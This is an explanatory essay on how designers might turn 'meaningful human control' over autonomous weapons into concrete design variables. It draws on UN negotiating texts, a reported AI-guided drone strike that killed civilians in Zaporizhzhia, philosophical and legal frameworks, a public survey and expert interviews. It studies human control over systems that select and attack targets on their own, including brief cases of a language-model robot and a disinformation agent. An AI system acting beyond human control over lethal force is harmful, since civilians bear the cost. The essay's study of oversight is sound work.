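# Design frameworks for meaningful human control over autonomous weapon systems

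## What meaningful human control asks of a weapon's designers

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone whose remote pilot picks every target does not meet this definition, however futuristic it looks. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this as the predominant view and notes that the US Department of Defense uses a variant of it. Whoever launches such a weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

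Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not machines, make the morally weighty decisions about force, under conditions that let them decide well. Article 36, a British NGO that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013 in a critique of British government policy. Officials had promised that weapons would stay under human control, and the group asked what kind of control they meant. Its later papers started from the premises that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. The group's *Target profiles* (2020) focused on the technology and proposed the "target profile", roughly the pattern of sensor data that triggers an attack, as a building block for rules.

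The phrase "meaningful human control" describes a goal, but an engineer who has to meet it also needs to know what the operator should see on the screen, how long the weapon may search, whether the weapon needs a radio link for calling it off, and how much training its crew needs. The phrase doesn't help answer any of these questions, and the official alternatives to it help only a little.

### Judgment, control and the order of the words

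The US Department of Defense avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". US officials have said at the UN that no single level of judgment suits every context, and on the usual American reading a person can exercise judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon without steering it by hand. A crew that never sees the target may therefore comply if the commander chose the area, time and weapon carefully.

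Parts of the directive are closer to engineering requirements. A weapon has to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or request operator input. Its interface has to show trained operators the system's state and give them clear procedures for switching it on and off. But someone still has to decide what "appropriate" means for each system, and the directive provides no scale for doing so.

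The newest wording comes from a UN Group of Governmental Experts, which spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces, covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

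Delegates disagreed over whether "judgment" or "control" should come first in the description of the human role. Earlier drafts called for "human judgment and control", while the adopted text calls for "control and human judgment". *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an OhmyNews article by a participant from a South Korean peace group, describes the dispute. Egypt's delegate objected that control is meaningful only when it rests on judgment, and that a state could satisfy the reversed phrase by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted judgment first. The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, succeeded in putting control first. In return, Ireland and Norway got an extra sentence saying that however a state exercises control, "human beings need to exercise judgement" about the measures that the law requires,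 and must put those measures into practice. The dispute matters to designers because a cut-out switch provides a means of control, but exercising judgment also requires enough information and time to know when to use it.

Other changes matter more to designers. The draft report of July 2026, on which the International Committee of the Red Cross commented in a working paper the next month, ICRC (2026), still included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The final version has none of the four and no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. On the penultimate day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, conceded that some delegations saw no shared interpretation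 of the terms in the paragraph on understanding a system, according to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). At a preparatory meeting the following week, also automatically transcribed, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he summarized the remaining requirement as being that it must be possible to understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Engineers are left to guess who must understand them, how well and how fast.

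It is also uncertain which components belong to a weapon system. In an EJIL: Talk! analysis, Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery would have been excluded because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text refers only to components "operating together". In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the node that spots a target and the node that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so on Sari's reading it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system. The chair maintained that the two wordings mean the same thing. If Sari is right, a design team could not be sure which equipment its requirements cover.

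Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the report as a non-binding text that could lead to treaty negotiations. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported such negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked the convention's Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

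They got something weaker. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. A company that starts on a new weapon this winter may well have no dedicated international rule to design to before late 2028, although the existing law of armed conflict still applies to the weapon.

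### A drone at a petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall beside it and exploded, killing three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental targeting system had guided the drone. Its sources were Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). They said that operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that once the drone arrived, software picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks of a kind it had learned to recognise.

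The evidence is decent but partly indirect. Investigators noticed that the drones lacked antennas for remote control, which alone proves little because a drone can also fly a pre-programmed route. Stronger evidence came from an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted contents included terrain images and code for recognising and attacking certain objects, such as propane tanks. However, the two intact drones that the Times reporters saw came from earlier attacks, so the reconstruction of this drone's last seconds relies partly on what similar drones carried. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that, "if confirmed", this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system.

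The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, published by the news site Semafor, obscures the part of the story that matters for design. People chose the petrol station, and software (if the investigators are right) chose the tank. In many earlier drones, an operator marked the target and software steered only for the last stretch. The new arrangement also gave software the choice of object, which the crew had previously made.

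People could disagree about whether humans controlled this attack. A campaigner would say that nobody decided to hit that tank with those people standing nearby. A defender of "appropriate levels of human judgment" could say that the crew exercised its judgment when it picked the station. Paragraph 25 of the UN report does not settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether sending a drone to a site counts as intervening in the selection of a target. The Geneva delegates argued over nearly the same problem two months later. Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the Red Cross wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", which would require a person to choose the individual objects. The final version uses "the specific group of targets", which arguably covers "the propane tanks at this station" even though no person singled out any one tank.

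The familiar "loop" labels are no better. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US Department of Defense, repeats the standard definitions in its footnotes: a person is "on the loop" if they can override the machine, and "out of the loop" if it selects targets and delivers force without any human input. A single label for the whole weapon does not show that the Zaporizhzhia crew was in the loop for the site but out of it for the object.

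Better control would not have guaranteed a better outcome either. The people involved sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. Control over the last few seconds might have spared the three victims, or it might only have made the hit on the tanks more accurate.

### Why none of these phrases is a specification

A specification is a requirement that somebody can check against the finished product. For example, one might say, with invented numbers, that the operator must see live video of the object for at least ten seconds before impact and be able to abort until two seconds before. A tester can measure this, an engineer can work out how much radio bandwidth it needs, and a commander can object that the enemy will jam the link. "Meaningful", "appropriate" and "control and human judgment" can't be tested or challenged in this way, because they don't specify which decision they apply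 to, who has to make it, with what information, or how long before impact.

Different professions fill the gap differently, often without noticing. A lawyer tends to ask whether the attacker could anticipate and limit the effects of the attack, and who is accountable for it afterwards. An officer thinks of the whole targeting process, in which staff study a target, approve it and set limits long before launch, so a weapon out of radio contact can still seem well under control. An engineer thinks of control as a signal path, in which a command goes in, the machine responds within so many milliseconds, and a sensor confirms the response. A psychologist asks whether a tired operator watching twelve screens will notice that something is wrong and dare to overrule the machine. All four could agree that the Zaporizhzhia drone needed "more human control" while each imagined a different design.

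Critics conclude that the term is too vague to regulate by, because if every state decides for itself what counts as meaningful, every state complies. The UN talks lend this objection some support. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, but that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods" themselves. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". ICRC's *Expert Meeting* report had already recorded broad agreement that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but much less clarity about its type and degree. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that in September 2025 delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate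 human judgment and control" meant.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, treat the vague term "meaningful human control" as a placeholder to be filled with more precise content, which a treaty could then adopt. This is a fair response to the vagueness, since many useful legal terms, such as "reasonable care", began as placeholders. But it works only if someone supplies that content in a form that others can check, and diplomats have so far spent much of their effort on choosing and arranging the words. They may have little choice, because 128 states can more easily reach consensus on language that each can read in its own way, while engineers need language that everyone reads the same way. Philosophers and lawyers have offered fuller accounts of control, and engineers and design researchers have begun to ask what a designer can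 vary.

### Systems, spaces and maps

Three terms from design research recur in that work. A robot lawnmower can illustrate them because, like an autonomous weapon, it chooses where to act once somebody has switched it on and left it.

A socio-technical system is the technology together with its users, their interaction, the organisation and the setting of use. For the mower, that means the machine, the owner, the phone app, the family rule that nobody starts it while the children are outside, and the garden with its pond. The same mower can be safe in one household and dangerous in another. Control also depends on the whole system, so an inspector who looks only at the machine will miss most of it.

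The design space is the set of all possible combinations of values for the design variables. Suppose the mower's maker has three choices to make. The mower can find its boundary by buried wire, camera or satellite positioning. It can run at any hour or only when somebody is at home. When it meets an unknown object, it can steer round it or stop and call the owner. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible mowers. A choice between two kinds of blade doubles the number to 24, and ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs, which is too many to compare one at a time.

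This is the reason for the design map, a layered diagram of the design variables that shows which choices affect which others. On the mower's map, a line joins "stop and call the owner" to the hours of operation, because the call is of little use when the owner is away at work. Another line joins the camera to the hours, because an ordinary camera sees badly at night. The layers separate what the household needs from what the maker chooses to meet those needs. The map lets the maker see, before building anything, that a change to the hours will upset two other decisions.

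In these terms, the Zaporizhzhia drone is one of a very large number of possible designs. People chose the site, software chose the object, and apparently no radio link let anyone call the drone off. A similar design would use the same airframe but add a link and a person who confirms the object. Another would let the drone attack only objects that its crew marked before launch. To map these alternatives, a designer first needs a list of the variables, and no treaty or directive contains one.

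## Where the design variables can come from

A designer first has to choose whose account of control to take the variables from. Philosophers ask what would make somebody responsible for an attack, and lawyers ask what the law of armed conflict requires a person to do. Members of the public can say which features they would spend money on, and experts can say how existing systems differ. The resulting lists differ, and some of their items are much harder to turn into engineering choices than a mower's boundary wire or hours of operation.

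### Responding to reasons

Much of the design literature builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see someone hurt in the street, know that he should help, and still be unable to go out, so his decision process doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the theory's two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

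Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what someone would believe if the facts were different. Suppose a crew relies on a system to report whether children are present at a target. The system tracks this fact if two conditionals hold:

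- If no children were present, the system would not report any.
- If children were present, the system would report them.

One correct report therefore proves little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Engineers should therefore vary the circumstances in tests and check that the output changes only when something relevant changes. A weapon must also pass a similar test showing that its behaviour would change if the reasons for the attack lapsed.

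Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver can't control the car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who lets a collision-avoidance system take over in an emergency should have checked beforehand that it would let him do what he ought to do. The designers have to make that check possible.

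Neither condition requires an operator to control the weapon directly. A system can be under meaningful human control while tracking the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if it sometimes ignores its operator. This makes the account flexible, but someone must still decide whose reasons count. If the crew of the Zaporizhzhia drone wanted to blow up the propane tanks regardless of bystanders, the drone may have tracked their reasons very well. A critic could reply that the lives of three civilians were the relevant reason and that nothing in the drone responded to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on tracking as a condition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, and that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) later set out to remove an ambiguity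 from the account so that designers could apply it more easily.

### From conditions to properties

Thirteen Delft researchers, van den Hoven among them, tried to bring the two conditions closer to engineering. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, knew what they wanted to achieve and which principles were supposed to secure it, so they brainstormed solutions that would fit both. They then grouped their ideas and condensed them into four properties:

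1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the machine stays inside it.
2. The people and the machine have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, for instance of what counts as a target.
3. The responsibility assigned to a person matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

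The first property extends an idea from automated driving. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which its automation is designed to work. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. A moral operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system, as designed, behaves in a morally acceptable way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but should be used on nails. A drone's technical domain might include any city in clear weather, while its moral domain might exclude a petrol station with people standing beside it. An engineer can write both domains as conditions and ask whether the sensors can detect when the drone leaves either one.

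A designer can check a system against the third property on paper by listing everyone who would be blamed for a bad strike and writing beside each name what that person could have done to prevent it. A crew with no radio link to a drone can't fairly be held responsible for its last seconds, but can be held responsible for launching it. The paper bases these properties on considered judgment, and no experiment supports them. Its worked examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, neither of which has an enemy trying to deceive it.

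Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, searched more widely. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, added related ideas such as contestable AI (systems whose decisions people can challenge), and condensed the material into nine principles for putting control into practice. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The other seven ask a designer to:

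- distinguish distal control, which society, regulators and designers exercise from a distance, from the proximal control of those close to the operation
- consider the whole system, including how its parts interact
- use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them
- update the design and people's roles after evaluation, and allow for learning by operators and machines
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
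- make clear how people and machines share control
- build in redundancy, meaning safeguards that still work when something else fails

Calvert describes redundancy as new to the theory, and it is also the easiest principle for an engineer to use. An engineer can add a second sensor that must agree with the first before a strike, and can work out its price and weight. Broad stakeholder involvement, by contrast, describes how to run a project and doesn't correspond to any component of the weapon. The principles work best as a checklist for spotting neglected variables. For example, a team that distinguishes between distal and proximal control can see that the ministry that approves a software update also controls the weapon, though it never sees a target.

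### What the law needs a person to do

Lawyers have looked for variables in what states and scholars already say. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, synthesised a framework at the University of Amsterdam's law faculty. Kwik read official statements, policy papers and academic papers from 2013 to 2021 and extracted the features that the proposals shared. Five elements came out:

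- awareness, which starts with the operator's knowledge of the weapon
- weaponeering, the military term for matching the type and quantity of weapons to the desired effect
- context control, or control over the circumstances in which the weapon operates
- prediction of what the weapon will do
- accountability for the result

The elements depend on one another. An operator can predict more by understanding the weapon and its surroundings, or by narrowing the context, for example with a shorter search time. A design team can change the first three elements fairly directly through training, the choice of warhead, and limits on area and time. Prediction and accountability look more like results to measure afterwards. One of the article's peer reviewers highlighted this point, calling it an important proposition that predictability and accountability are goals of control, not facets of it. The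 same reviewer thought the article might underestimate how opaque artificial intelligence is.

Because the list comes from what many parties already say, states should find it relatively easy to accept. But the method can't identify a variable that those parties overlooked. Calvert also finds it striking that the operator is the only human agent in Kwik's framework, although many other people can influence a weapon. Calvert suspects that Kwik left out society and government deliberately.

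Kwik looked for elements common to all weapons, whereas a lawyer and a philosopher in Italy argued that the required control should differ from one weapon and use to another. Having described the phrase as a placeholder in 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, proposed two years later what should fill it. They begin with three roles that people must always keep:

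- The *fail-safe actor* stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. Even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, they would make different ones, such as taking a turtle for a rifle, and a person could catch some of these.
- The *accountability attractor* is someone whom a court could punish for a war crime. Criminal law requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who could not foresee the weapon's behaviour may have neither.
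- The *moral agency enactor* makes sure that a moral agent, which a machine is not, decides whether people live or die.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of control secures all three roles for every weapon. The Dutch government, for example, held that commanders could exercise enough control when planning an attack. This may work for a known, fixed target, but it doesn't help when civilians enter the area after launch. A ban on all autonomy would also prohibit defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and whose autonomy has gone unchallenged in international forums. Supervision with a veto suits such defences, but it can become a formality when a weapon acts faster than its supervisor can think. People also tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only task is to overrule a decision the machine has already made.

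They therefore propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes *what* the weapon is for, *where* it will operate and *how* it works, and the "then" part prescribes one of five levels of control:

1. L1: A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. L2: A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. L3: A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
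4. L4: A program selects and attacks targets under the supervision of a person who can abort.
5. L5: A program selects and attacks targets within the mission's goals, and nobody intervenes after activation.

By default, every weapon would need L1 or L2. States could allow exceptions only by international agreement, and L5 would be ruled out altogether. L4 might suffice for a purely defensive system that shoots at objects. L3 might suffice for targets that staff had chosen in planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. L3 might also suffice for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas. A weapon's ability to learn, swarm or loiter would push the requirement back towards L1 and L2. Israel's Harpy NG, for instance, can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar, and in that time the enemy may move a mobile radar next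 to a school.

This model gives an engineer a more definite answer than the other accounts, but hard cases remain. If a person orders a salvo of missiles to destroy one specific line of tanks, Amoroso and Tamburrini count the targets as human choices, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. If a British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" for anything that looks like a valid target, they count the targets as the missile's choice and would not grant it an exception. The Zaporizhzhia crew could claim to have chosen specific targets ("the tanks at this station"), while a critic would say that they had drawn a small kill box in a city. The model applies the stricter level in doubtful cases, but it does not specify how small a box must be before its contents count as a person's choice.

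Relying on a scale raises another difficulty. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a single ordered scale of autonomy leaves out context and differences of function. The "if" part restores much of that context, but L3 still covers both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who has two seconds to press "approve". Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with this separately, by requiring systems to give operators understandable information and reasons for a proposed target, and by requiring training on the weapon's limits. The strict default is also a political obstacle, because it would apply even to Iron Dome until states agreed on an exception.

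### What people would pay for

Designers can also ask the people in whose name armed forces act. Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the values that matter to everyone a technology affects and turning them into technical requirements. The doctoral thesis *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) adapts the method to autonomous weapons in four steps. Designers analyse the context, identify the values, formulate design requirements and build prototypes. In a hypothetical case, the value "protect civilians" might lead to the rule "do not strike near bystanders", and then to the requirement that the weapon detect any person within 50 metres of the target and break off.

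Umbrello adapts value-sensitive design for machine learning because engineers may not be able to see how a system has learned something, and a system that keeps learning may lose the values they built into it. The adapted method therefore continues throughout the system's life, so that the team can monitor the system and redesign it if necessary. It also distinguishes values that a design should promote from those it must only respect. Calvert regards value-sensitive design as a supporting method because it does not directly concern control. Designers can use it to derive variables from values, and the variables they derive depend on whom they consult.

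Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, consulted 1,980 Australians between March and May 2023. They drew the sample from an online panel and weighted it to match the population by age, gender and education. They used a participatory value evaluation, in which participants act as the decision-maker and choose features within a limited budget. The budget in this study covered about a quarter of the options, whereas simply rating values would have let participants call everything important. Engineers, legal and ethical scholars and NGO representatives had helped choose the study's two systems and their features.

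In one task, participants considered a submarine that clears mines and detonates them by itself at 99% confidence. They moved four sliders, each with four positions, to add human control, sonar sensors, Australian and allied components, or batteries. They raised human control least often, and 31% left the submarine fully autonomous. Another 61% moved that slider one step, so that the submarine would need permission below 99% confidence. Only 6% always required permission, and 1% also wanted hourly monitoring.

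The other task concerned a drone that drops bombs and hits the intended target in 98% of cases. Participants could buy or refuse seven features:

| Feature of the drone | Share of participants who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
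| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues statistically clustered participants by their pattern of choices and found distinct groups that don't show up in the averages. For the submarine, 69% of participants spread their budget over all four values, 15% put reliability first and spent little on human control, and 8% did roughly the reverse. The remaining 9% added almost nothing, perhaps because they didn't take the task seriously or couldn't work the sliders. For the drone, nobody in the largest cluster (58%) chose human-assisted decision making, whereas 99% of the smallest cluster (19%) did. Everyone in the remaining 23% chose the emergency communication system, and a little over two-fifths of them also chose human assistance.

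Participants also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers coded 700 participants' explanations. Many wanted the machine to work reliably, return, and provide evidence of what it had hit. Some thought a submarine far from people needed little supervision but a drone over houses needed a person to check the target. Of those who had left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% chose human assistance for the drone. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that focusing on human control can mean overlooking other public concerns, such as reliability, verifiability and retrievability.

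That conclusion seems sound, but the percentages do not measure how much Australians value human control in general. Participants' choices depended on each feature's price as well as its appeal, and the researchers set the prices with the help of experts. Participants also began with machines that sounded very accurate, which may have made human help look like poor value. The two tasks differed in weapon, format and options, so the study can't show which difference changed people's minds. The headline finding that a third of participants opposed autonomous systems also needs qualification. Before the tasks, 54% supported technology that can detect and strike a target and 33% did not, but most of those opponents (25% of all participants) objected "unless" it did so better than humans.

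The study's written answers may be more useful to a designer than its percentages. For example, whether a weapon can return to base and whether it records its strikes are concrete variables that appear in neither the philosophers' properties nor Kwik's five elements.

### What experts can and can't supply

The remaining option is to ask people who build, operate or study these weapons how one system differs from another. In a repertory grid interview, the expert compares example systems and names the contrasts between them, such as continuous control versus set-and-forget. The contrasts are in the expert's own words, not in categories chosen beforehand by philosophers or lawyers. Engineers can often use them immediately because they describe differences between systems that people could build. The interviews may also bring up practical matters, such as the time needed to retarget a weapon,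 that a theory of responsibility would not cover.

But experts' use of a distinction does not show that it should matter. They might all separate propeller drones from jet drones, even if the difference has no bearing on who controls an attack. They might also omit the risk to bystanders because every system they compare poses it. Agreement among them would show only that they share a vocabulary. Experts also cannot speak for the public. Those in the Australian project linked video recordings to accountability, but Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that many participants wanted the recordings so that they could verify what had happened.

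A design team can therefore sensibly treat the contrasts that experts draw as candidate variables. It can then use law and moral argument to rule out some settings and identify necessary variables that the experts forgot, and use public consultation to find further gaps. This doesn't settle whose reasons count or how small a kill box must be, but it lets the team start with variables that it can set.

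| Source of variables | What it supplies | How its authors obtained it | What an engineer can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking and tracing | Philosophical argument from theories of responsibility and knowledge | Test responses under changed circumstances; identify a person who understands the system | Leaves open whose reasons count |
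| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Four properties | Structured brainstorming across disciplines | Write down a moral domain; match responsibility to ability and authority | Worked examples include no weapons |
| Calvert | Nine principles | Synthesis of work in three fields | Check a design for neglected people and safeguards | Mixes product features with ways of working |
| Kwik | Five elements | Review of official and academic texts | Adjust training, munitions and context; then assess prediction | Includes only the operator |
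| Amoroso and Tamburrini | What, where and how properties; five levels of control | Legal and ethical argument | Derive a required level for a weapon and its use | Exceptions need international agreement |
| Umbrello | A route from values to requirements | Adaptation of value-sensitive design | Translate stakeholders' values into requirements | Results depend on whom the team consults |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Public priorities and concerns | Budgeted choices by 1,980 Australians | Find missing variables; see who favours which trade-off | Results depend on prices and options |
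| Expert interviews | Contrasts between systems | Comparison of example systems | Use the contrasts as candidate variables | No authority on what ought to matter |

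## Eliciting variables from experts with repertory grid interviews

In a repertory grid interview, the interviewer asks an expert how example systems differ, rather than asking directly what makes control over a weapon meaningful. An officer would probably answer the direct question by reciting doctrine, and a philosopher by offering a theory. The expert's contrasts become the rows of a table, the systems become its columns, and the expert rates each system on each contrast.

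### From relatives to prototypes

George Kelly, an American clinical psychologist, published the technique in 1955. As Gaines and Shaw recount in *Personal Construct Psychology and the Cognitive Revolution*, Kelly noticed that Freudian explanations often helped his clients. He then made up explanations, some deliberately preposterous, and many of those helped too, as long as they fitted the facts as the client saw them and suggested a new way to approach the future. This helped persuade him that people act on their own interpretations of the world, so a psychologist needs to find out what distinctions a client draws.

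His test asked clients to compare people they knew, three at a time. The George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods* gives the example of someone who considers her mother, her father and herself. She might answer that she and her mother trust people, whereas her father suspects their motives. "Trusting versus suspicious" is then one of her constructs, a contrast between two poles that a person uses to tell cases apart. (The method's literature calls the cases "elements".)

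The interviewer needs both poles because one word can belong to several contrasts. *Personal Usability Constructs* (Hertzum, Clemmensen and colleagues, 2011) points out that "simple versus complex" differs from "simple versus powerful", where "simple" suggests weakness, and from "simple versus engaging", where it suggests dullness. Similarly, an expert who calls a weapon "autonomous" might be contrasting it with one that a pilot steers or with one that behaves predictably, and a designer would need to know which.

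Kelly preferred his clients to mark only whether a construct applied to each person. Later users mostly switched to rating scales, which produce numbers that a computer can analyse. In the 1980s, programmers began using the grid to build expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning, because specialists often struggled to put their knowledge into words. Boeing developed a program for this purpose. Gaines and Shaw tested the approach on a method for setting up business accounts that rested on seven known distinctions. They report that experienced accountants' grids revealed these distinctions, although the accountants had no explicit knowledge of the method. This result is encouraging, but meaningful human control has no similar set of known distinctions against which to check experts' grids.

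In *Capturing Design Space From a User Perspective*, Hassenzahl and Wessler (2000) applied the repertory grid to prototypes that designers had developed in parallel. They assumed that the constructs people produce when comparing a set of products describe the design space as users see it, and that this can help a team separate good ideas from bad ones. EduTech Wiki's *Repertory grid technique* quotes their example of a person who distinguishes two cars as "fancy" and "conservative". This construct describes the cars, but it also shows what the person notices about cars. A weapons expert's constructs likewise reflect both the weapon and the expert, so a design team can't assume that they are purely properties of the machine.

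The technique is between an open interview and a questionnaire. In an open interview, people can raise anything they like, but the researcher must then interpret hours of transcript and has no obvious way to compare respondents. A questionnaire yields comparable numbers, but only on topics its author thought of. With a grid, respondents in effect write their own questionnaires and then fill them in. The drawback is that no two questionnaires have the same questions.

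### Eight cases and twelve experts

*Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince, 2025) applies the technique to human control, which it describes as a new use. The three researchers work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, UNSW Canberra and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and Boshuijzen-van Burken also took part in the Australian public consultation. From March to May 2024 they held twelve two-hour interviews with experts in Australia and the Netherlands: three philosophers, four specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four engineers or AI experts, and one person from the military. Each expert had more than ten years of relevant experience. About half were interviewed in person and the rest by video call.

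Every expert received the same eight cases, each on a sheet with a name and some photographs. The interviewer read a description of each case aloud.

| Case | What it does | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Car | Carries its driver through traffic | The driver steers throughout; licences, road signs and speed limits reduce the danger |
| 2. Reaper | Flies as an armed drone, sometimes thousands of kilometres from its crew | A pilot and a sensor operator watch live video and guide the aircraft and its weapons |
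| 3. Anti-radar loitering munition | Circles for up to two hours and dives into a radar | The user enters the radar's signature before launch and has no contact afterwards |
| 4. Anti-personnel mini drone | Looks for a particular face and shoots that person in the head | The user uploads a photograph before launch and has no contact afterwards |
| 5. Language-model robot | Carries loads, recovers soldiers or uses weapons | The user types any instruction, which a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) interprets |
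| 6. Robot teammate | Thinks along with people and takes the initiative | It makes agreements with people and ranks below them, like a junior soldier |
| 7. Cyber-attack agent | Spreads between computers but does damage only at a uranium centrifuge, like the Stuxnet virus | Its makers can change it to spread more easily, but can't control or recall it after release |
| 8. Cognitive-warfare agent | Spreads false stories on social media and learns to persuade better | The user directs it with typed instructions |

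Only the two fire-and-forget drones, cases 3 and 4, clearly meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The other cases widen the comparison, so the resulting variables describe control over machines in general and may not all matter for weapons.

The interview began with about ten minutes of practice comparing a cat, a fish, a dog and an elephant. An expert shown the cat, the dog and the elephant might pair the cat with the dog because both make suitable pets and the elephant does not. The expert named both poles of the contrast and moved on to another set of three. After running out of new contrasts, the expert rated all four animals on each one, from 1 at the pole that described the pair to 5 at the opposite pole.

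The expert then did the same with the real cases for about an hour. The interviewer showed three of them and asked which two were alike and different from the third "from a perspective of control in a socio-technical system". This wording should discourage contrasts such as "has propellers" without prescribing an answer. The expert also had a sheet showing the parts of such a system as a reminder.

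Suppose the three cases are the Reaper and the two fire-and-forget drones. One expert might pair the fire-and-forget drones because nobody can steer them after launch. Another might pair the Reaper with the face-hunting drone because both can attack people, and a third might pair it with the anti-radar drone because such weapons already exist. All three answers are correct, but the last doesn't identify anything a designer can set.

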